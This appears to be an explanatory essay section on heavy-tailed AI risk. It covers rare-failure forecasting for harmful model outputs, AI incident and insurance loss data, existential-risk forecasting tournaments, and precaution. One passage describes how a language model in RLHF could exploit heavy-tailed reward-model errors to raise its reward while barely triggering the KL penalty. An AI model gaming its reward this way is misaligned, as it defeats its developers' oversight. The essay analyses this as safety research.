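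Rare failures are hard to find by testing, because developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and users then send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated, for each test query, the probability p that the model would respond with a particular harmful behavior. They then used extreme value theory to forecast the highest p among a much larger number of queries, which they called the worst-query risk.

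Jones and colleagues converted each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assumed that the tail of the scores is roughly exponential, as in the Gumbel type. They plotted the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they were, fitted a straight line and extended it. Under this assumption, −ln p for the worst query falls as a power of the number of queries. For example, if the exponent is −0.1 and the worst of 1,000 queries has a p of 1 in 10,000, the worst of 100,000 queries should have a p of about 1 in 330.

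They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasting the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. For comparison, they also fitted a lognormal model to the whole sample:

| | Fit to the ten highest scores | Lognormal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error in worst-query risk, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
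| Average error in total risk from 1,000 test queries, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Total risk here is the probability that at least one response in the deployment is harmful. It can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful one.

The fit to the extremes did better, and it more often erred on the safe side. But its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. The forecasts came within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time, so if both figures describe the same forecasts, the rest were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The test was also easier than forecasting for a real deployment. The small and large sets of queries came from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask and attackers adapt to the model. The largest deployment that Jones and colleagues simulated was also far smaller than a real one.

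The same query can also produce thousands of harmless answers before it produces a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models trained to refuse such requests. They first collected one answer to each request, with the model choosing the most likely word at every step, and then randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each.

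| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two models that looked equally safe after one try differed by ten percentage points after 10,000 tries. Getting 10,000 harmless answers in a row rules out only failure probabilities above about 3 in 10,000, so a million repetitions could still produce up to 300 harmful answers. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. They did not test models that reason at length before answering, or conversations longer than one turn, so the percentages may not apply to the most advanced systems.

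### From failures to losses

Neither study shows that harm from AI is fat-tailed. A probability cannot exceed 1, so its distribution cannot have a power-law tail. Both studies also count a harmful answer the same way whether it would embarrass a company or help kill people.

Insurers separate the two quantities by writing total losses as Z_1 + Z_2 + … + Z_N, where N is the number of events and each Z is the size of one loss. If the losses are independent and fat-tailed, the probability that the total exceeds a very high level x is approximately the average number of events multiplied by P(Z > x). Halving the failure rate then halves the chance of a disaster of a given size but doesn't change alpha. The studies of rare failures help to estimate N, but researchers need data on Z to find out whether the tail is fat.

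In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues doubt that anyone can specify the distribution of Z for advanced AI, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Regulators may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how much harm it does. Carpenter and colleagues propose that some teams write detailed accounts of imagined catastrophes while separate teams of insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and costs. This could reduce the number of surprises, but it would not supply data on the tail, because the estimates would still be expert judgments. The difficulty of listing harms is also not evidence that their distribution has a fat tail, because an unforeseen harm can be small.

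Incident databases are the obvious source of data on the sizes of losses. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analyzed 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates each one from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only ten are rated 5.

The ratings rank incidents by severity but don't measure how much more damage each level represents than the one below. The database is therefore consistent both with an unremarkable pattern of losses and with one in which a handful of events dominate the total. If each step up the scale doubles the loss, the ten worst incidents together did about a seventh as much damage as the 1,166 minor ones. If each step multiplies the loss by ten, they did about 86 times as much.

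Giudici and colleagues report that environmental and infrastructure harms are the most "concentrated," meaning that their incidents are spread most unevenly over the five positive ratings. Environmental harm scores highest because almost all of its incidents have the same low rating, so a high score does not mean that a few disasters caused most of the damage.

### What insurers expect

Insurers have a direct interest in the tail because they would have to pay for extreme losses. Trout and colleagues compared an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use from 2023 to 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the two years. They caution that the data are noisy and cover a short period.

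But they also see signs that the worst losses are growing. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a solar company sued Google over false statements in its AI search results that had allegedly cost the solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since filed a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI companies. Trout and colleagues conclude that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if little is done to control the largest risks.

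This is a conditional forecast, and the examples do not establish that the tail is getting fatter. The largest loss on record tends to rise as incidents accumulate, even if the distribution of losses stays the same. With four times as many draws from a Pareto distribution with an alpha of 1.5, the largest would typically be about 2.5 times as large. The increase in the examples is much greater than that, but they are only a selection of incidents, and several of the later ones are unresolved lawsuits. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

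The argument about shared suppliers is stronger because it identifies a mechanism. Three companies provide the underlying models for more than 80 percent of business deployments, so a defect in one of those models could cause losses at thousands of firms at once. Insurers rely on losses at different firms being independent, and these would not be. Even if each firm's loss were small, the combined loss to an insurer would be very large.

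Cyberattacks and software outages already work this way, so they are the nearest comparison. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024 to identify more than 150 events that hit several organizations. Using the same procedure as Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, it finds that the number of victims per event is consistent with a power law with an alpha of 0.74. (Both papers report the exponent of the density, which here is 1.74.) With this alpha, events ten times as large are about 5.5 times as rare, so each tenfold increase in size adds about 1.8 times as much to the expected number of victims as the one before it. Most of the expected total therefore comes from the largest possible events, and the data contain few or none of those.

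However, they could not rule out a lognormal distribution. They also counted victims rather than money, so to estimate losses they assumed that an event with 100 times as many victims costs 100 times as much. On this basis, they expect a loss of about $200 billion once every 206 years on average, but the standard deviation of that estimate is 621 years.

Even the cost of a single well-known event is uncertain. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike software update disabled computers around the world. The dataset that Henderson and colleagues used puts the loss at $1.7 billion, while Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions for the United States alone. When estimates of individual losses differ this much, an estimate of alpha for AI would be unreliable even if there were enough events to calculate one.

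### Heavy tails in training

Heavy tails could also cause trouble during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to give answers that score highly on a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate them. The reward model makes mistakes, and the language model may learn to exploit them. Developers therefore usually penalize the language model for drifting too far from its original behavior, and measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its current and original distributions of answers.

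Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this safeguard can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Suppose the language model behaves as before, except that with a small probability q it gives an answer whose reward exceeds t only because of the reward model's error. Its average reward rises by at least about q · t. The KL divergence is only about q · ln(q/S(t)), where S(t) is the probability that the original model gives such an answer.

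If S(t) is t^(−2), a model that earns a mistaken reward of 1 million once in 100,000 answers raises its average reward by 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.00016. Rarer answers with larger errors would make the divergence even smaller. The penalty barely increases, and the model is no more useful than before, because 99,999 of every 100,000 answers are the same. If the tail is exponential, with S(t) = e^(−t), the same increase in average reward achieved this way produces a divergence of about 10, which a penalty can easily discourage. Kwa and colleagues also showed that when errors are thin-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality, weakening the penalty leads to better answers.

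Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in existing reward models by searching for answers with unusually high scores. The results were consistent with thin-tailed errors, so they found no sign that these models meet the condition for catastrophic failure. Such a search cannot rule out a heavy tail further out, and they warned that future sources of reward might have one.

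## What follows for estimates of AI catastrophe and for decisions?

Because there is so little data on the size of AI losses, estimates of catastrophe rest on judgment and are usually given as a single probability. Taleb argues that a single probability is the wrong thing to estimate when a risk is fat-tailed. His best-known opponent on this point is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who runs forecasting tournaments.

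### Probability and expected harm

*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2020) describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but has bet on a fall. This is consistent if, for example, the market has a 90 percent chance of rising by 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of falling by 20 percent, because the average move is then a loss of 1.1 percent.

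Forecasts of disasters have the same gap. A forecaster gives the probability that some harm X will exceed a threshold K, such as a million deaths. The expected harm from events above K is

K · P(X > K) + ∫_K^∞ P(X > x) dx

The first term counts every such event as if it did harm of exactly K, and the second adds the excess. The second term is comparatively small far out in a Gaussian tail. For a Pareto tail, the total is alpha/(alpha−1) times the first term, by the conditional-mean formula. That is 1.5 times at an alpha of 3 and about 7.7 times at 1.15. A 1 percent chance of more than a million deaths therefore means 15,000 expected deaths from such events if alpha is 3, and about 77,000 if it is 1.15. At an alpha of 1 or below, where Taleb places wars and pandemics, the total is infinite unless the toll has a cap.

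Taleb concludes that skill at forecasting probabilities does not carry over to forecasting harm. The formula supports this only when alpha is uncertain or changing. If alpha is known and fixed, a forecaster who correctly raises the probability of crossing K from 1 to 2 percent also correctly doubles the expected harm. But if alpha falls from 1.5 to 1.1, the multiplier rises from 3 to 11, so expected harm nearly doubles even if the probability of crossing K halves.

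In 2022, Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo called Tetlock's research on superforecasters, the people with the best tournament records, a "masquerade" that passed off tournament results as estimates of tail risk. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were never meant to estimate tail risk. A US intelligence research agency had sponsored them to improve analysts' judgments about near-term events. The organizers chose questions about events that experts considered 10 to 90 percent likely, because a question that everyone gets right can't be used to measure skill.

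Tetlock and his coauthors also argued that Taleb cannot do without probabilities, because anyone who demands precautions against one imagined disaster but dismisses another has tacitly judged the first more likely. Better forecasts also allow precaution with fewer false alarms. In their hypothetical example, a superforecaster who wants to catch 84 percent of real threats has to accept false alarms in 50 percent of harmless cases, while an ordinary forecaster has to accept them in 67 percent. They treated the choice of where to set the alarm as a value judgment and left it to policymakers. They conceded that training probably helps less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows where it stops helping.

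In their rejoinder, *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues also argued that an error in a probability can produce a larger error in the estimated size of an event. To estimate how large a once-in-a-century war would be, an analyst has to work backward from a probability to a size. If the probability is off by a factor of two, the size is off by a factor of 2^(1/alpha), which is 1.26 at an alpha of 3 but 4 at an alpha of 0.5. Taleb and colleagues showed that the expected size can be infinite, but only because their model lets the true probability be arbitrarily close to zero.

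They also asked whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 percent would change any practical decision. Tetlock and colleagues had offered an example more favorable to forecasting, in which a US president learns in the fall of 2019 that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 has risen from 1 to 10 percent. The usefulness of a better estimate depends on how much the probability changes and what the decision-maker can do about the risk. Neither can be determined just from knowing that the distribution of outcomes has fat tails.

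### Extinction as a yes-or-no event

Taleb accepts that some outcomes are binary, such as an election result or a patient's survival. Human extinction is close to binary too. If K is the whole population, the death toll cannot exceed K, so the expected number of deaths from extinction is its probability times the population. The objection about payoffs therefore has little force against a forecast of extinction.

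The fat-tail argument still applies to some extent to smaller catastrophes. Forecasters often define a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, so the toll can vary by a factor of ten before it reaches the whole population. If the toll follows a Pareto distribution up to that cap, an alpha of 1.15 makes the average toll about 2.9 times the minimum, instead of 7.7 times without the cap. With an alpha of 0.63, Cirillo and Taleb's estimate for wars, the average is about 4.6 times the minimum instead of infinite.

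Counting future generations makes extinction a far greater loss, though people disagree about how much those generations should count. The expected loss is the probability of extinction multiplied by the value that would be lost, so the more future generations count, the more important it is to estimate the probability accurately.

The other problem, the lack of feedback, remains. Tournaments commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). If an event has a true probability of 0.1 percent, a forecaster who calls it impossible scores, on average, only one millionth worse than one who gives the true probability. Logarithmic scoring penalizes that mistake far more severely, but only once the event has happened, and nobody would be left to score forecasts after an extinction. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*,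 Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, tried a modified design from June to October 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organizers then merged groups of superforecasters with groups of experts, and later showed each merged group the other groups' arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage.

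The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. For questions about the more distant future, they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This gives people a reason to take such questions seriously, but it rewards knowing what others believe, which may be wrong.

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Months of discussion and payments for persuasive arguments changed few minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most worried about AI made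 unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is no prospect of an embarrassing correction.

Neither median represents a whole profession. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in such risks.

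The wording of a question can matter even more. In a separate survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2 percent. When the researchers gave the same people examples of very unlikely events and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X," the median fell to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop. The effect would probably be smaller for superforecasters, who are used to small probabilities, and for the experts, many of whom had settled views, but the tournament did not test this.

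### How the forecasts have scored

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the average probability that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
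| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were more accurate on all four, though both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The four results are not independent, because they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple extrapolation of trends. Participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risk.

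Later reviews also found that most forecasters had underestimated AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting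 Agenda*, reports that as late as that summer, leading human and AI forecasters had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 at 5 percent, even though AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions.

Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate, and others were too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent; the actual figure was 40.7 percent. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of the scenario's writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), first estimated actual progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace and later at about 75 percent. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

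These scores are evidence about how fast AI improves, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous it is, because a superforecaster could accept that AI will improve quickly and still disagree about the danger. When the tournament asked superforecasters to assume that human-level or economically transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose to only about 1 percent. The experts' median was 3 percent even without that assumption.

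Resolved questions about smaller disasters might eventually help test forecasts. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 3 percent chance, there is only about a 5 percent chance that none will happen. If the correct figure is 0.38 percent each, the chance that none will happen is 68 percent. Testing a forecast of 1 in 10,000 this way would take about 30,000 questions.

### The dismal theorem

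In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman asked what happens to the expected loss from climate change when nobody knows how wide the distribution of damage is. He found that under certain assumptions the expected loss is infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

If future consumption is a fraction e^(−y) of today's, a larger y means greater damage. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar rises as consumption falls, in proportion to e^(eta·y), where eta measures risk aversion. With an eta of 2, halving consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. If y is Gaussian with mean m and a known standard deviation sigma, the expected value of that dollar is finite and equals e^(eta·m + eta²·sigma²/2).

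Now suppose an analyst has to estimate sigma from n past observations. Many values remain possible, so the analyst averages the corresponding bell curves, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. The wide curves dominate the far tail of this mixture. With a standard choice of prior, the result is a Student's t distribution, which has a power-law tail with an alpha of about n. Its probabilities fall as a power of y while the value of a dollar rises exponentially, and an exponential eventually outgrows any power. The expected value of a dollar is therefore infinite, and it remains infinite even though more data raise alpha.

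William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem holds only under two special conditions. The value of a dollar has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of near-zero consumption has to fall slowly enough. If either condition fails, the expected loss is finite. The first condition also implies that society should give up almost everything to remove a tiny chance of total ruin, but people do not behave that way about the risk of an asteroid impact.

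Weitzman recognized that infinite losses could not guide policy and suggested capping the loss at some value for the survival of civilization. The answer then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the cap. Nordhaus's objection does not undermine the first half of the argument, that uncertainty about a model's parameters fattens the tail of its predictions. An analyst who uses a single best estimate of sigma will therefore understate extreme risks. For AI catastrophe, the theorem makes the expected loss infinite only if someone first treats extinction as an infinite loss.

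### Ruin and repeated risks

A gamble with a 1 percent chance of ruin looks acceptable if it is taken once. Someone who takes it 100 times has only about a 37 percent chance of surviving (0.99^100). Taleb's example is a casino. If 100 people gamble for a day and one goes bankrupt, the other 99 can carry on. If one person plans to gamble for 100 days and goes bankrupt on day 28, they can't gamble on the remaining days.

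A process is non-ergodic if the average over many players differs from what a single player experiences over time. Suppose a coin toss raises a player's wealth by 50 percent on heads and cuts it by 40 percent on tails. Average wealth grows by 5 percent a round, so players who start with $100 have an average of about $13,000 after 100 rounds. But a player who gets 50 heads and 50 tails ends up with about 50 cents. The average is high because a few players win enormous amounts. Humanity has only one history, so an average over many imagined histories can make a gamble look better than it is likely to turn out.

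Repeated risks of ruin, however, make ruin certain in the long run only if they do not shrink fast enough. If each new generation of a technology carried half the risk of the one before, starting at 1 percent, the chance of surviving all of them would be about 98 percent. Whether successive AI systems become safer or more dangerous is an empirical question that we cannot settle by appealing to non-ergodicity.

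### The precautionary principle

Taleb and four coauthors turned the argument about ruin into a rule in a 2014 paper, *The Precautionary Principle*. They would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local and recoverable harms, but would forbid any action that might cause irreversible harm to the whole system unless its proponents can show with near certainty that it is safe. Their main example was genetically modified crops, which can spread and interact with ecosystems worldwide. They treated nuclear power more leniently because the damage from an accident is more localized.

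In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute placed a similar burden of proof on AI developers. It called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and said developers should build such systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable.

Tetlock and colleagues object that a strong precautionary principle gives a veto to anyone who can tell a frightening enough story, whether about modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb and colleagues reply that they apply the principle only to systemic risks from fat-tailed, multiplicative processes. This excludes many cases, but someone still has to decide whether AI belongs to that class and how plausible a path to ruin must be before the principle applies, a threshold that the mathematics does not supply.

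The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long made another objection, that inaction carries risks too. If humanity faces a 0.5 percent risk of ruin each year, its chance of surviving a century is about 61 percent. If a new technology carried a one-time risk of 10 percent but cut the annual risk to 0.1 percent, that chance would rise to about 81 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that taking a large risk can improve the odds of survival. A defender of precaution can fairly reply that any estimate of the one-time risk would be a guess and that waiting might reduce the risk.

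Clancy examined a real case of this trade-off by weighing the benefits of faster science against the danger of engineered pandemics. If civilization is certain to survive, faster science is worthwhile in the model as long as the new dangers add less than about 0.15 percent to annual mortality, and the tournament's forecasts fall well below that. Once extinction is possible, the result depends on whose forecasts Clancy uses, because the experts' implied annual extinction risk is about 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, speeding up science is not worthwhile under the experts' figures if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. Under the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth far more to reach the same conclusion. Resolving a disagreement this large could therefore reverse the decision, even though improving a probability from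 15 to 17 percent may change nothing, as Taleb and his coauthors suspected.

### The upside tail

Fat tails can also justify bets that will probably fail. Taleb notes that a financial option can be attractive even if it has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying off, and venture capitalists reason the same way. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, described a similar strategy for charity, which he called "hits-based giving." The funder accepts that most grants will achieve little, in the hope that a few will achieve enough to justify the rest. One of his examples was Katharine McCormick's funding of research on the contraceptive pill.

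Some evidence for heavy-tailed impact comes from global health. In 2013, the philosopher Toby Ord compared published estimates for 108 health programs and found that the best did about 60 times as much good per dollar as the median. But errors in the estimates can make the tail look heavier than it is, because the programs at the top include those that researchers have overrated the most. The charity evaluator GiveWell found that mistakes in one of these estimates, for treating intestinal worms, had made the treatment look about 100 times as cost-effective as it was.

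AI safety has no agreed unit of impact, so nobody has measured the tail of its impact distribution in the same way. Citations to scientific papers are heavy-tailed, which suggests a few AI safety projects will attract most of the attention, but attention is a poor measure of how much a project reduces risk.

Harm may be heavy-tailed too, and a funder who looks only for large successes will miss that risk. In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, to influence how the company handled safety. The grant could be among the most valuable in the history of philanthropy if that influence made powerful AI safer, or among the most harmful if the money mainly helped to start a race between AI companies.

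Funders cannot tell from past grants whether the benefits or the harms are larger. If impact has equally fat tails in both directions with an alpha of 1.25, Taleb's calculation for symmetric distributions implies that a funder would need more than 570,000 grants to estimate the average impact as reliably as with 30 observations from a Gaussian distribution. Funders make at most a few thousand grants, so they have to judge the possible harm of each large one before they make it.
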